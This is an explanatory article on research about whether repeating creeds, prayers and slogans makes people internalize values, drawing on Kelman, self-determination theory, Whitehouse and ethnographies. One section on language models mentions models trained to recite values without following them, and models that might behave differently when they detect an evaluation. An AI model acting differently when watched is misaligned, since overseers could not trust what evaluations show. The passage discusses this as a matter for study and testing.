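# What ritual repetition research says about internalizing values through repeated exposure

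## Compliance, internalization and identity

Many religions, states and movements have their members repeat set words for years. Christians recite creeds, Jews and Muslims say fixed prayers at fixed hours, and schoolchildren in several countries pledge allegiance to a flag. Their leaders usually hope that members will come to believe what they repeat. Anthropologists, psychologists and economists have studied whether this happens, and researchers who train language models on written statements of values now face a similar question.

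Two members of a congregation may say the Nicene Creed together every Sunday for different reasons. The first believes what she says, and the belief affects how she spends money and treats strangers. The second knows the text equally well but says it because his wife would be upset if he stood silent. Both have repeated the creed the same number of times, and a visitor in the next pew would notice no difference in how they say it.

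### An old problem

Jewish law has had words for this difference since antiquity. In rabbinic usage, *keva* means an appointed or regular act, sometimes a perfunctory one, while *kavvanah* means intention, attention or devotion, according to *Kavanah and Keva*, a set of sources on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts. In the Mishnah, the law code of about 200 CE, the rabbis consider a man who happens to be reading the biblical verses of the Shema, the declaration of God's oneness, when the hour for reciting it arrives. He has fulfilled his obligation only if he directed his heart, though the words are the same either way. An editorial note in the Posen Library's *Mishnah Berakhot* describes a tension between the duty to say standard prayers at set times and the idea of prayer as heartfelt speech.

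Rabbi Eliezer was stricter. He held that a person whose prayer is fixed has not made a supplication at all. Later rabbis disagreed about what he meant by "fixed". In the passage printed in the Posen Library's *The Babylonian Talmud on the Tefillah*, Rabbi Oshaya takes it to mean that the prayer weighs on the person like a burden, while other rabbis look to the language in which the person prays. On Rabbi Oshaya's reading, a person can say the same words daily for fifty years without the prayer being "fixed", so long as he is not trying to get them over with. Rabbi Shimon's advice, which the Jewish education journal HaYidion reprints, was to make prayer a plea for compassion instead of something fixed. That is a lot to ask. It is insulting to talk to a friend without paying attention to one's own words, but nobody recites a fixed text to a friend three times a day. An essay from the Institute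 for Jewish Ideas and Ideals takes seriously the worry that the demand is unfair or even impossible.

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, recommended religious practice as a way to reach belief. In his notes on why it is prudent to bet on God's existence, an imagined listener follows the argument but replies that he is so made that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to start where other converts started, "by acting as if they believed, taking the holy water, having masses said". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* identifies two pieces of advice here, to act like a believer and to suppress the passions that stand in the way of belief. Pascal expected the acting to weaken the passions. He also conceded that the practice *vous abêtira*, literally "will make you a beast". Critics answer that someone could follow the prescription exactly and still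 fail to believe.

Pascal's claim can be checked against evidence because he was predicting how a course of practice affects the person who follows it, whereas the rabbis were ruling on what counts as prayer.

### Kelman's three processes

The psychologist Herbert Kelman supplied much of the vocabulary for studying internalization. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) traced his scheme to an experiment from his doctoral research. Seventh-grade pupils received a message about comic books that contradicted their views, then wrote essays giving their opinions. One group was strongly encouraged to agree, with an attractive and assured reward for doing so, while another had much more freedom. The pressured group agreed more in its essays, but questionnaires before and after showed that attitudes changed more in the freer group, even among pupils who had written against the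 message.

So pressure can increase public agreement without increasing private acceptance. Kelman soon found this two-way distinction too coarse. Religious converts, prisoners under "thought reform" and children copying their parents do change their beliefs, but the new beliefs depend heavily on outside support. He therefore distinguished three processes.

- **Compliance.** A person accepts influence to win a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. The behaviour appears when the influencing person or group can observe it.
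- **Identification.** A person accepts influence to keep up a relationship, with someone else or with a group, that forms part of their self-image. The behaviour appears when that relationship is salient, meaning present in the person's mind.
- **Internalization.** A person accepts influence because the content fits their own values. The behaviour appears whenever those values bear on the matter at hand.

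Identification is the least obvious of these, and it matters a good deal for ritual. According to Kelman's *The Place of Ethnic Identity in the Development of Personal Identity*, a person who identifies really does believe, in private as well as in public, but the belief stays "encapsulated", cut off from the rest of that person's values. A third churchgoer, alongside the pair above, might believe every line of the creed among his fellow parishioners but never think of it on a Monday, when he is deciding whether to cheat a supplier.

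Kelman (1958) tested the scheme in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*. Black first-year college students each heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speakers differed in their source of power over the listener. One had means control (the ability to supply or withhold things the listener needs), another was attractive (someone with whom a listener would want a continuing relationship), and a third was credible (expert and trustworthy). The speaker in the control condition was low on all three.

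The students then completed three opinion questionnaires, one with the speaker salient and the students under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker salient but no surveillance, and one with neither. Students who had heard the speaker with means control showed changed opinions only under surveillance. The change depended on salience for those who had heard the attractive speaker, and on neither surveillance nor salience for those who had heard the credible speaker.

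The design is useful because it measured the students' opinions repeatedly. A single questionnaire answered under the speaker's surveillance would have recorded their agreement but not the reason for it. The experiment is limited as evidence about ritual, though, because the students heard one recording, once. Kelman designed the original model for a one-time, one-way message and extended it to long relationships only later. The experiment shows that people can profess opinions for different reasons, but it doesn't test whether reciting an opinion a thousand times changes a person's reason for professing it.

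Another study, from 1960, came closer to showing what internalized opinions look like. Listeners heard a recording in favour of a new programme of science education. In one version, groups the listeners admired supported the programme and groups they disliked opposed it. In another, the speaker explained how the programme would serve the value of personal responsibility. Opinions formed after hearing the second version depended less on how salient the speaker was, were more flexible and complex, and carried over more readily to other issues.

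Kelman observed that people who internalize a recommendation seldom adopt it whole; they alter it to fit their own situation. Accurate recitation is therefore weak evidence that someone has internalized a recommendation, and may even be evidence against it. Internalization is also not good in itself. Kelman gives the example of an authoritarian who adopts racist attitudes because they fit an already paranoid view of the world.

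His definition is also narrower than ordinary usage. If people internalize only what fits the values they already have, it is unclear how children acquire their first values. In the following sections, internalization more broadly means adopting a value from outside so that it guides one's conduct without outside pressure.

### From outside pressure to one's own values

Kelman asked when a behaviour appears, whereas self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, arranges a person's reasons for the behaviour on a scale. In *Catholic Guilt?*, Sheldon (2006) applied this scale to religious life by asking churchgoers why they prayed, attended church, gave money and read the Bible.

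| Motivation | Example of a reason to pray | Degree of internalization |
|---|---|---|
| External | It will help one get to heaven | None |
| Introjected | One would feel guilty or bad about oneself otherwise | Partial |
| Identified | One feels it is right, even when it is not enjoyable | Full |
| Intrinsic | It is interesting or enjoyable | Automatic |

Deci and Ryan's fuller scale has another step, integrated motivation, between identified and intrinsic motivation. At this step, the person has endorsed the value and also reconciled it with everything else they care about. Someone who sincerely values forgiveness but keeps up a feud with a brother for twenty years has identified with the value without integrating it.

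Intrinsic motivation, at the top of the scale, attaches to an activity, so a man who comes to church because he loves to sing may hold none of the beliefs in the hymns. For questions about values, the most important step is from introjected motivation ("I would feel guilty") to identified motivation ("I think this is right"). According to Sheldon, parents and other authorities help people make this step when they leave room for free choice, and hinder them when they use force or guilt. Kelman's result with the seventh-graders fits this. Surveys suggest that the mix of motives varies between denominations.

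The word "identification" now has three meanings. In Kelman's scheme, it refers to belief that depends on a relationship. In self-determination theory, identified motivation means following a value because one regards it as one's own and important, which is much closer to what Kelman called internalization. In research on groups, identification means seeing oneself as a member. A woman can feel strongly Catholic, and so have strong group identification, but reject her church's teaching on contraception and have no identified motivation to follow it. Sheldon measured the two separately in his student samples, using a multi-item scale for identified motivation and a single question for religious identity, "How important to you is your identification with your religious orientation?" From here on, "identification" alone has Kelman's meaning, and the other two are called "identified motivation"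 and "group identification."

### Tests of internalization

Neither theory includes a measure that would work for a creed, a school pledge and a language model alike. The five tests below draw on both theories, but they are this reference's own and not an established scale.

1. Does the value hold when nobody is watching?
2. Does it hold in new situations, which the teaching did not cover?
3. Does it hold when following it is costly?
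4. Does it hold against contrary pressure?
5. Does the holder call it their own?

The classic test for compliance is whether a person keeps up the behavior in private. This does not rule out introjection, because people can feel guilt when they are alone. Someone who prays alone every night out of dread would pass the test, and only asking whether they hold the value as their own would reveal the difference. But that question is a poor test by itself, because people already claim a belief as their own when they recite a creed. A creed begins with "I believe", and a churchgoer who is merely complying says those words every week.

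New situations test whether a value has spread beyond the setting in which the person learned it, and an encapsulated belief should fail this test. Situations that require personal sacrifice or put contrary pressure on the person test the value's strength. Failures in these situations should be read with some charity because, as Kelman pointed out, an internalized value does not always prevail over competing values and the demands of a situation. Someone who gives only when the collection plate is in public view gives us more reason to doubt their generosity than a generous person who walks past one beggar.

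His 1958 experiment covers the first test well and the second only partly. It does not cover the third, because the students lost nothing by agreeing with a recording on the last questionnaire.

### What people repeat

"Repetition" also covers four kinds of exposure: hearing the same words, saying them, performing acts, and meeting the same content in varied forms. A single Sunday service can include all four. A worshipper hears the creed from the people around her and speaks it herself. She kneels, takes bread and puts money in a plate. She also meets the creed's content in a sermon, a hymn and a story about a saint. Each kind of exposure can also occur without the others. People hear an advertising slogan hundreds of times without ever speaking it, and a monk under a vow of silence may perform acts of devotion for days without a word. Familiar words might come to seem true merely because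 they are familiar, speaking them might commit the speaker, and an act of sacrifice might persuade those who see it. Since these would be different mechanisms, a laboratory finding about overheard statements can't be assumed to apply to prayer.

Verbatim repetition means hearing, reading or speaking the same words again, while varied repetition means encountering the same content again in different words, forms or settings.

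Ritual is narrower than repetition. Hobson, Schroeder and Risen (2018), in *The Psychology of Rituals*, define a ritual as a predefined sequence that is rigid, formal and repetitive, belongs to a larger system of symbols and meaning, and contains elements with no direct practical purpose. Laying the Seder table at Passover is a ritual because each item has its exact place and its moment in the evening, whereas an ordinary dinner table can be laid in whatever way is convenient. These features can vary in strength. A family's holiday customs may be full of meaning but fairly loose in form, while the compulsive rituals of some mental disorders are completely rigid but mean little.

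Hobson and colleagues also use meaning to distinguish ritual from habit. The two may look identical from outside but differ in how the performer understands the act. If the husband attaches no meaning to the creed, his recitation may be closer to a habit than to a ritual, even though he says every word alongside his fellow worshippers. A study of people who find a ritual meaningful may therefore have selected people who were already persuaded by it.

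### The same question for language models

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text. In pretraining, developers give it a very large body of general text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually follow more probable. Midtraining continues this on a smaller body of selected text. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, then having it generate its own answers and reinforcing those that score well with human raters or automatic graders. At any stage, developers can add value text, meaning text that states, explains or illustrates the values they want the model to have. Some use machine-written articles, stories or memos, a method called synthetic document training. Training on value text directly rewards better prediction of that text.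 A model that completes every sentence about honesty correctly may still give a user a false answer, and experimenters have trained models that recite values without following them. The question about the two churchgoers therefore applies to models too, and most of the tests need little change. One can check whether the model behaves the same when nothing in its input suggests an evaluation, when the case is unlike any in the value text, and when a user argues for the opposite. The test of ownership works poorly for models because a developer can write "these values are my own" straight into the training text.

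## What ritual theory and fieldwork say repetition does

Unlike Pascal, anthropologists studied repetition to learn how a religion lasts for centuries, with thousands of people who will never meet saying the same words. A tradition can last even among people who have learned its words without adopting its values, so explaining how it survives doesn't by itself explain how people internalize those values.

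### The doctrinal mode

The British anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse has worked out the role of repetition in the most detail. His *Modes of Religiosity* starts from the premise that any religion needs people who can remember its teachings and rites and want to pass them on. He thinks religions meet these needs in two ways. In the imagistic mode, people go through rare, highly emotional rites, such as painful initiations, which they remember as events in their own lives. In the doctrinal mode, they perform calm rites daily or weekly and hear the same teachings again and again. A single tradition can contain both modes.

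Frequent repetition stores a religion's teachings in semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, such as the capital of France. Episodic memory holds particular events, such as a first kiss. People seldom know when or how they picked up general knowledge. A regular churchgoer can't remember a particular Sunday service from three years ago, but she can say what happened, because the same thing happens every week. Repetition lets a religion maintain a much larger and more complicated body of doctrine than people could retain if they heard it once a decade.

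The movements of the ritual go into a different kind of memory, the kind that lets a cyclist balance without thinking. Someone who kneels, stands and sings every week soon does so partly out of habit. Whitehouse doesn't mean this as a criticism of anyone's faith, since any repeated action becomes habitual. He infers that people who perform a rite without reflection come up with fewer theories of their own about its meaning and more readily accept the official one, which matters a great deal for values.

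Repetition also makes departures from the standard version easy to spot. A congregation that has heard a creed a thousand times will notice if the priest changes a line. This lets leaders police the doctrine, and a central authority with a ranked priesthood tends to develop for that purpose. Watson-Jones and Legare (2016), in *The social functions of group rituals*, explain the same stability without relying on frequency. Participants cannot see how a ritual's actions would physically cause its effect, and the community prescribes how to perform them, so a worshipper who doesn't know why the priest lights the left candle first has no basis for suggesting a better order.

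A worshipper shaped in these ways by the doctrinal mode knows the doctrine, performs the rites with little effort and has few unorthodox ideas about them. That could describe the wife who believes the creed or the husband who says it to keep her happy. Accepting an official meaning because one has never thought about it is a weak form of acceptance. Kelman noted that people tend to adapt what they internalize, so a low rate of private interpretation may even be evidence against internalization.

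Frequent repetition of the same sermons and rites can also bore people until they lose the motivation to continue, which Whitehouse calls the tedium effect. Routinized religions keep their followers with threats such as damnation and incentives such as salvation, but he points out that these work only on people who already believe the teachings. The religions therefore have to persuade people through skilled oratory, a coherent theology with unfalsifiable premises, and moving stories that listeners can connect with their own lives.

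In this account, repetition makes the doctrine memorable, the ritual automatic and heresy easy to notice, while the preacher persuades people that the doctrine is true. Much of good preaching is itself varied repetition, in which the doctrine stays the same and the stories and applications change.

In *Conjectures, Refutations, and Verification*, a reply to critics, Whitehouse (2002) describes how a ritual can continue after people forget its meaning if nobody keeps persuading them of it. He says that most Lutheran worshippers in Finland today could not explain why the minister faces away from them at certain points in the service. For Martin Luther's followers in the sixteenth century, the meaning of the Christian rites was a revelation, which preachers delivered and then sustained with constant sermons. Modern worshippers still perform the rite without knowing the explanation, and he calls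 the result "empty procedures". He offers Finland as an illustration, not as survey data. He also makes a falsifiable prediction that any religious tradition made up entirely of rituals for which people know no religious justification will rapidly become extinct. He thinks the evidence from ethnography and history favours this prediction but admits that researchers need much more.

### The Kivung and its splinter group

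Whitehouse developed the theory from fieldwork in the late 1980s with the Pomio Kivung, a religious movement in East New Britain, Papua New Guinea. Whitehouse's *Memorable Religions* (1992) contrasts the movement with the religion of Papua New Guinea's Baktaman people. According to the anthropologist Fredrik Barth, the Baktaman communicate their religious understandings mostly without words. Kivung members express theirs mainly in words, through an elaborate cosmology with official interpretations.

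*Inside the Cult* (1995), Whitehouse's book on the movement, describes its routine. Members expected their dead ancestors to return and bring an age of plenty. They laid out food for the ancestors in temples, day after day, and met regularly to hear speakers explain laws modelled on the Ten Commandments. The routine was neither frightening nor ecstatic, and it took up a large share of members' time.

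In the village of Dadul, some Kivung members formed a splinter group around two local men who announced that the ancestors would soon return. The group took up new and far more emotional rites, held feasts and kept vigil at night. The ancestors did not return, and the members later went back to the ordinary Kivung routine. Whitehouse argues that boredom with the routine had made them ready for something more exciting, and that the excitement renewed their commitment to the movement.

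The members in Dadul who grew bored with the routine still believed what it taught. They still expected the ancestors to come, but sooner. People can therefore grow bored with a ritual without losing the beliefs it teaches. The years of repeated teaching may even have given the splinter group the beliefs it acted on, although evidence from a single village cannot establish that.

McCauley and Lawson (2002), in *Bringing Ritual to Mind*, reanalyse the same fieldwork and disagree with Whitehouse about why people perform emotional rituals rarely and calm ones often. Whitehouse attributes the pattern to the way memory works. McCauley and Lawson think the ritual's form, meaning the part a god plays in it, matters more and largely determines both how often people perform it and how much emotion it arouses. On their view, when a god acts through a qualified person, as in an ordination, the effect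 lasts and nobody needs to repeat the rite, so people mark it with special clothes, music and food. When people act towards a god, as in an offering, they have to keep repeating the rite.

If they are right, we learn little about frequency itself by comparing a weekly service with a once-in-a-lifetime initiation, because the two are different kinds of act. Any attempt to learn what repetition does by comparing existing religions has the same problem. Nobody has assigned some villages to perform a rite daily and others to perform the same rite once a generation.

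### Belonging and fusion

In *The Ties That Bind Us* (2014), Whitehouse and Jonathan Lanman argued that the two modes bind people together in different ways. Frequent, routine ritual produces group identification with everyone who shares the doctrine and practices, including strangers in other countries. Rare and painful ritual produces identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with the group so strong that people experience an attack on it as an attack on themselves. Whitehouse and Lanman proposed that fusion develops through episodic memory. People remember an ordeal for life, reflect on it for years and come to feel that it made them who they are, so others who went through it seem to share part of their self.

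*The cognitive science of religion* (White, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a review that Whitehouse co-wrote, summarizes some of the tests. In a 2017 project, researchers built mathematical models of how shared suffering could lead to extreme cooperation, then tested the predictions with online experiments and with groups that included soldiers, people who do extreme sports, and twins. The results supported a link between painful shared experiences and fusion. In a 2011 study, Quentin Atkinson and Whitehouse compared ethnographic and historical records from many cultures. Imagistic practices tended to go with bonding in small groups, and doctrinal practices with more intensive agriculture and larger, more complex societies.

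*A sacred commitment* (Stein, Hobson and Schroeder, 2021) describes a survey of Catholics on the Way of Saint James, the pilgrimage route to Santiago in Spain. Pilgrims who took part in more ritual acts, such as wearing a scallop shell or leaving stones along the road, felt more oneness with the group when they finished, and still did three months later. But people choose whether to wear the shell, and those who feel closest to the other pilgrims might be the most likely to wear one.

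This work supports the claim about ordeals better than the claim about routine. Doctrinal religion correlates with large societies, which fits the idea that weekly ritual makes people identify with strangers, but large societies differ from small ones in many other ways. The critique *How Ritual an Animal?* proposes instead that doctrinal ritual mainly legitimates hierarchy and does much less to hold large societies together. If so, a weekly service might mostly teach people whose authority to respect.

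Fusion and group identification are also bonds with people, and someone can have either without sharing the group's values. A soldier may be willing to die for his unit and still think the war is a mistake. Even where routine ritual does lead people to believe what other members believe, the result could be identification in Kelman's sense, a belief that is not connected to the rest of their lives.

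### Whether ritual crowds out thought

Whitehouse attributes the lack of reflection in routine ritual to habit. Schjoedt, Sørensen, Nielbo and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive resource depletion in religious interactions*, propose instead that rituals use up or switch off the attention people need to interpret events for themselves. This would leave participants without their own interpretation and so more open to the one a religious authority gives them before or after the ritual. They trace the effect to three features of ritual and offer preliminary evidence on each.

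- **Hiding emotion.** People who must look calm during an ordeal spend attention on controlling themselves. At a Spanish fire-walk, participants' hearts averaged 179 beats per minute on the coals, yet they said afterwards that they had been calm, and they remembered almost nothing. Two months later they described more details with more confidence, but video recordings showed that most of the new details were wrong.
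- **Actions without a visible purpose.** Viewers pressed a button whenever they thought one meaningful unit of action had ended and another had begun. They divided purposeless sequences into more pieces than purposeful ones, which suggests that they were attending to small movements. Familiarity with the sequences made no difference.
- **Trust in an authority.** Christians who believed in healing prayer listened to prayers in a brain scanner. When they thought the speaker was a known healer, activity fell in frontal regions that help people to notice and correct errors. Those with a larger fall found the speaker more charismatic and felt God's presence more strongly. Secular listeners showed no such difference.

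In *Ritual and acquiescence to authoritative discourse*, Whitehouse (2013) agrees that people in routine rituals reflect less and defer more, but he attributes this to frequency. In his view, a puzzling action on its own leads people to speculate about its meaning, and they stop only when they have performed it so often that they no longer notice it. He cites earlier research on Greek fire-walkers in which the more intense rituals led participants to a wider range of personal interpretations. He also points out that many rituals have no official interpretation to accept.

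If Schjoedt and colleagues are right, one demanding ceremony could make people receptive to doctrine, and the effect would not fade with familiarity. On Whitehouse's account, by contrast, a community has to keep repeating the rite and teaching the doctrine alongside it.

The evidence cannot settle this. In the same exchange, Paulo Sousa and Claire White observed that people can forget the details of a fire-walk and still understand what it means. The walk lasts only seconds, so there is little to remember, and the increase in recalled details was not statistically significant. They also argued that a ritual's stereotyped, repetitive movements are easy to predict, which should leave attention free for interpretation. Schjoedt and colleagues conceded that they knew of no systematic study in a religious setting of whether depletion makes people more open to suggestion. They pointed to a laboratory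 experiment in which mental fatigue had that effect, but it relied on ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply. When 23 laboratories jointly tried to reproduce ego depletion in 2016, they found an effect close to zero.

Even a confirmed effect would not settle whether participants internalize the belief. Someone who accepts a belief because they were too distracted, or too used to the rite, to form another view may easily give it up when offered a reason to doubt it. None of these studies followed participants long enough to find out.

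### Ritual that does not need belief

Other theorists think ritual can be effective whatever the participants privately think. Roy Rappaport, an American anthropologist, made the best-known case in *Ritual and Religion in the Making of Humanity* (1999). In his view, anyone who performs a liturgy thereby accepts the order it expresses. This acceptance is public, visible to the performer and everyone present, whereas belief is private and may change from one day to the next. Among the Maring of Papua New Guinea, with whom Rappaport had lived, men who danced at another group's festival thereby pledged to help their hosts in war. A man who danced with misgivings had still made the pledge, and his hosts could hold him to it.

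On this view, the husband who says the creed for his wife's sake has really accepted an obligation, and his neighbours may fairly reproach him if he breaks it. But he hasn't necessarily acquired a motive to keep it when they aren't looking.

In *The Archetypal Actions of Ritual* (1994), Caroline Humphrey and James Laidlaw draw a related conclusion from Jain temple worship in the Indian city of Jaipur. In everyday life, what a person is doing depends on what they intend, so a raised hand may be a greeting or an attempt to stop a taxi. But a worshipper who dabs sandalwood paste on a statue has performed that act of worship whether she is thinking about purity or her son's examinations. Humphrey and Laidlaw found that worshippers gave different meanings to the same act, and sometimes none at all, while religious teachers urged them to perform it with the right thoughts. The rabbis who ruled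 that a man must direct his heart when he says the Shema were making the same kind of demand, which people add to a ritual because the outward act does not guarantee the right thoughts.

In *Ritual and Its Consequences* (2008), Adam Seligman and three co-authors argue that asking whether participants sincerely mean what they say misunderstands ritual. In their view, ritual creates a shared "as if". Someone who says "please" when asking for the salt treats the other person as free to refuse, though both know the salt is coming, and the courtesy makes the dinner better. Religious ritual lets people act together as if the world were orderly and whole, and they have to keep repeating it because the world keeps failing to be so.

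Maurice Bloch took a more critical view of ritual in a 1974 essay, *Symbols, Song, Dance and Features of Articulation*, which drew on the formal oratory and ceremonies of the Merina of Madagascar. He argued that formality restricts a speaker's choice of words, word order, tone and volume, as well as the replies others can give. A villager can disagree when a neighbour suggests moving a fence, but during a song he can only join in, keep quiet or disrupt the whole occasion. As speech becomes more formal, it becomes less able to make claims that someone could dispute and works more as an exercise of authority. Verbatim repetition is an extreme case because it fixes every word in advance.

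Each of these positions can explain how people recite faultlessly for decades without internalizing anything, and each allows that some reciters come to believe. In *The question of the relationship between religious ritual and religious beliefs*, Shabalina (2025) connects the two possibilities by proposing that people need only procedural beliefs to begin a ritual, such as that they ought to perform it and that it follows a certain order. Performing the ritual then gives rise to experiences and broader religious beliefs that justify it. This closely resembles Pascal's advice to begin with the holy water. The model is theoretical, however, and gives no estimate of how often the broader beliefs fail to develop.

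### Cairo, Syria and the late Soviet Union

Three ethnographies describe people who repeated prescribed words for years, with very different results.

Saba Mahmood's *Politics of Piety* (2005) studies women in 1990s Cairo who met in mosques to learn how to live as pious Muslims. They used prayer, among other practices, to train themselves to want to pray, and did not assume that the desire had to come first. In one conversation, a young woman admitted that she had trouble getting up for the dawn prayer. A more experienced woman told her to look at how she behaved the rest of the day, such as whether she lost her temper or spoke badly of people. She said that waking would be easier if the young woman acted with God in mind all day. Some women also worked at weeping during prayer to develop the fear and awe of God that the tears expressed.

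The women used the same words and movements five times a day but treated each prayer as an exercise they could do well or badly, which is far from the autopilot Whitehouse describes. By their own accounts, they would pass most of the tests of internalization. They prayed at home, where no teacher could check. They applied what they learned to quarrels, clothing and work, and gave up sleep for it. Some persisted when their husbands objected. They also regarded the values as their own.

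Lisa Wedeen's *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999) describes Syria under President Hafiz al-Asad. Official rhetoric made absurd claims about him, such as that he was the country's leading pharmacist. Syrians repeated these claims at rallies and in schools, though hardly anyone believed them. They acted as if they revered him and joked about it in private. Wedeen argues that the regime still gained from the performance. A government that can make people say things both sides know to be false shows them its power, and everyone who joins in helps enforce the rule on everyone else. An unbelievable slogan may work better for this purpose than a plausible one, which people might repeat because they believe it.

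The Syrian case is almost pure compliance. It partly resembles Seligman's "as if", since nobody present mistakes the words for sincere description, but the Syrians could not refuse to say them.

*Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005), by Alexei Yurchak, is about the last generation to grow up in the Soviet Union. While Stalin lived, he could rule on whether a text was ideologically correct. After his death nobody had that authority, so officials protected themselves by copying phrases that others had already used, and speeches and newspaper articles grew more and more alike. At meetings of the Komsomol, the Communist youth league, members voted for resolutions they had hardly listened to. Voting kept them in good standing and let the organizers get on with other things, but few people attended to the resolution's literal meaning.

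Yurchak argues that many of these people cared about equality, education and helping one another, which they thought of as socialist values, and that they were not all secretly cynics. A Komsomol secretary might copy out an empty report in the morning and spend the afternoon organizing something he thought worthwhile. The formulas had stopped conveying the values, but some people held them anyway, presumably because they had met them in other forms, at school and in their dealings with friends and colleagues. A researcher would have underestimated Soviet citizens' commitment to these values by measuring their attention to the slogans, and overestimated it by looking at their votes.

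People in all three cases repeated their formulas for years, so the number of repetitions does not explain why the outcomes differed, but the cases also varied in other ways. The Cairo women joined by choice, whereas Syrians and Soviet citizens faced penalties for refusing, which were much heavier in Syria. The women's prayers were connected with what they did for the rest of the day, and companions helped them notice when they fell short. Syrians who praised the president's skills as a pharmacist were not expected to treat their neighbours differently as a result. The women found the content of their texts believable before they began, the Syrians found theirs ridiculous, and the Soviet formulas had become so fixed that people no longer used them to say anything in particular.

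All of this fits self-determination theory's account of free choice and pressure, but we cannot tell from these cases which differences mattered, because they all vary together. The Cairo women had also selected themselves. A woman who goes to a mosque to become more pious already values piety, and Mahmood would have been less likely to meet women who tried the exercises, felt nothing and stopped coming. Prayer may have deepened a commitment the women already had but been unable to create one.

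Fieldworkers also depend on what people tell them. Syrians had good reasons to be careful about what they told a foreign researcher, and many of Yurchak's informants were recalling Soviet life after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Still, a few well-observed cases are enough to show that something can happen. Wedeen's Syrian cases refute the idea that people who repeat a statement for long enough must come to believe it. Mahmood's evidence makes it plausible that attentive repetition can be part of how adults reshape what they want, though other methods are needed to determine how large a part it plays.

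### The claim that ritual internalizes values

In psychology, Stein and colleagues argue more generally that ritual changes the performer as well as signaling loyalty to others, and that it does so even when the person is alone and the ritual has no value as a signal. They call the result internal commitment, which includes internalizing the group's values. Earlier research had mostly treated ritual as a costly signal, by which members prove their loyalty.

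They give two reasons to expect this. First, because rituals are formal, rigid and repetitive, large numbers of people can perform them identically and so express the same values, as Muslims all over the world do when they face Mecca to pray. Second, because a ritual physically represents the group's values, performing it reminds people of them. The cases above weaken both reasons. Syrians expressed the same sentiments in unison, and reminding people of a value doesn't help if they don't hold it.

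The authors cite two papers for what they call a direct link between ritual and internalization. Philip Tetlock's *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) reviews how people think about sacred values, such as their outrage at offers to trade one for money, but it is not about ritual. *Religion, group threat and sacred values* (2012), by Hammad Sheikh and colleagues, is much more relevant. It reports that people who take part in religious ritual and feel that their group is under threat are more likely to treat a preference as sacred. Refusing to trade a value away is a reasonable sign that someone would keep it even if that meant giving something up. But devout people may attend more rituals because they already hold more things sacred, so the association does not show that ritual leads people to treat preferences as sacred.

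The rest of the evidence in the review mostly concerns attachment to the group. In an experiment by Stein and other colleagues, Jewish and Muslim participants read a message from someone who wanted to move circumcision ceremonies into hospitals. The Jewish participants were more outraged and recommended harsher punishment. The researchers attribute this to the more ritualized form of the Jewish ceremony, but the two groups differ in many other ways. Defending a ceremony against change also shows only that people value the ceremony, not what they think of their religion's other teachings.

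One study that the review cites is weak evidence against its claim about solitary ritual. Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2009) found that people who attended religious services more often were more likely to support suicide attacks, an extreme form of sacrifice for a group, but people who prayed more often were not. Prayer is the more private of the two, so if repeating a ritual in private strengthened commitment in general, one would expect frequent prayer to be related to support too. However, support for violence is an odd measure of commitment, and many people's prayers may make them less likely to support it.

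Stein and colleagues write that researchers have largely overlooked how ritual affects the performer's commitment, and they call for new experiments. They suggest comparing public rituals that demand a lot from the performer with private ones that demand almost nothing. If a short prayer said alone still increased the person's commitment, its value as a signal to others could not explain the increase. Experiments in which people practise a newly invented ritual come close to this design, because participants cannot have chosen the ritual out of an existing faith. To test internalization, researchers would also have to measure how participants act on the value itself, as well as how close they feel to the group.

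## Laboratory experiments on hearing a statement again and again

The Cairo women, the Syrians and the Soviet citizens differed in so many ways that fieldwork cannot isolate the effect of repetition. An experimenter can randomly choose which statements a person hears once, nine times or never, so her earlier beliefs can't explain any difference in how she later judges them. But the statements are usually trivia that participants have no reason to care about, and the whole exposure may take only an hour.

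### Familiarity and liking

In 1968 the American psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that people come to like a thing more simply because they encounter it repeatedly, which he called the mere exposure effect. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, he drew on evidence about how often people use words and how they evaluate them, contact and attraction between people, and familiar music. In much of this evidence, liking could have led to the exposure, since people seek out friends and replay songs they already like, so Zajonc also ran experiments. In one, participants pronounced nonsense words they believed were Turkish, some of them 25 times, and then guessed what the words meant. They guessed more favorable meanings for the words they had encountered more often.

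In 2017 R. Matthew Montoya and colleagues combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rises with exposure and later falls, in an upside-down U. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) cites this meta-analysis as putting the peak at about 62 exposures. But Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U for things people saw and not for things they heard, so it is weak grounds for expecting a congregation to tire of the Lord's Prayer after two months of saying it daily.

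Exposure also does not always produce liking. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on a study of faces that found no mere exposure effect. The researchers suggested that people may be reluctant to say they dislike someone based on their face alone.

Liking the words of a creed is also very different from holding its values. Many lapsed Catholics, for example, still love the sound of the liturgy.

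### Familiarity and truth

People tend to rate statements as truer when they have seen them before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the standard experiment, participants first read plausible statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, often while doing an unrelated task such as rating how interesting each one is. Minutes, days or weeks later, they rate the truth of a second list that mixes old statements with new ones. Researchers measure the effect by subtracting the average truth rating of the new statements from that of the old ones.

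Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies with weak results that seemed to be missing from the literature, they estimated that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

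This is a small effect, but intelligence and knowledge offer little protection from it. Researchers have found it in five-year-olds and eighty-year-olds, in people who already knew the relevant fact, and in people who could earn money by answering accurately. However, De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, tested two groups, of 113 and 430 people, in five sessions over 33 days, and found that susceptibility differed substantially between individuals in a way that resembled a stable trait. Hearing the same creed equally often may therefore increase one person's belief in it considerably more than another's.

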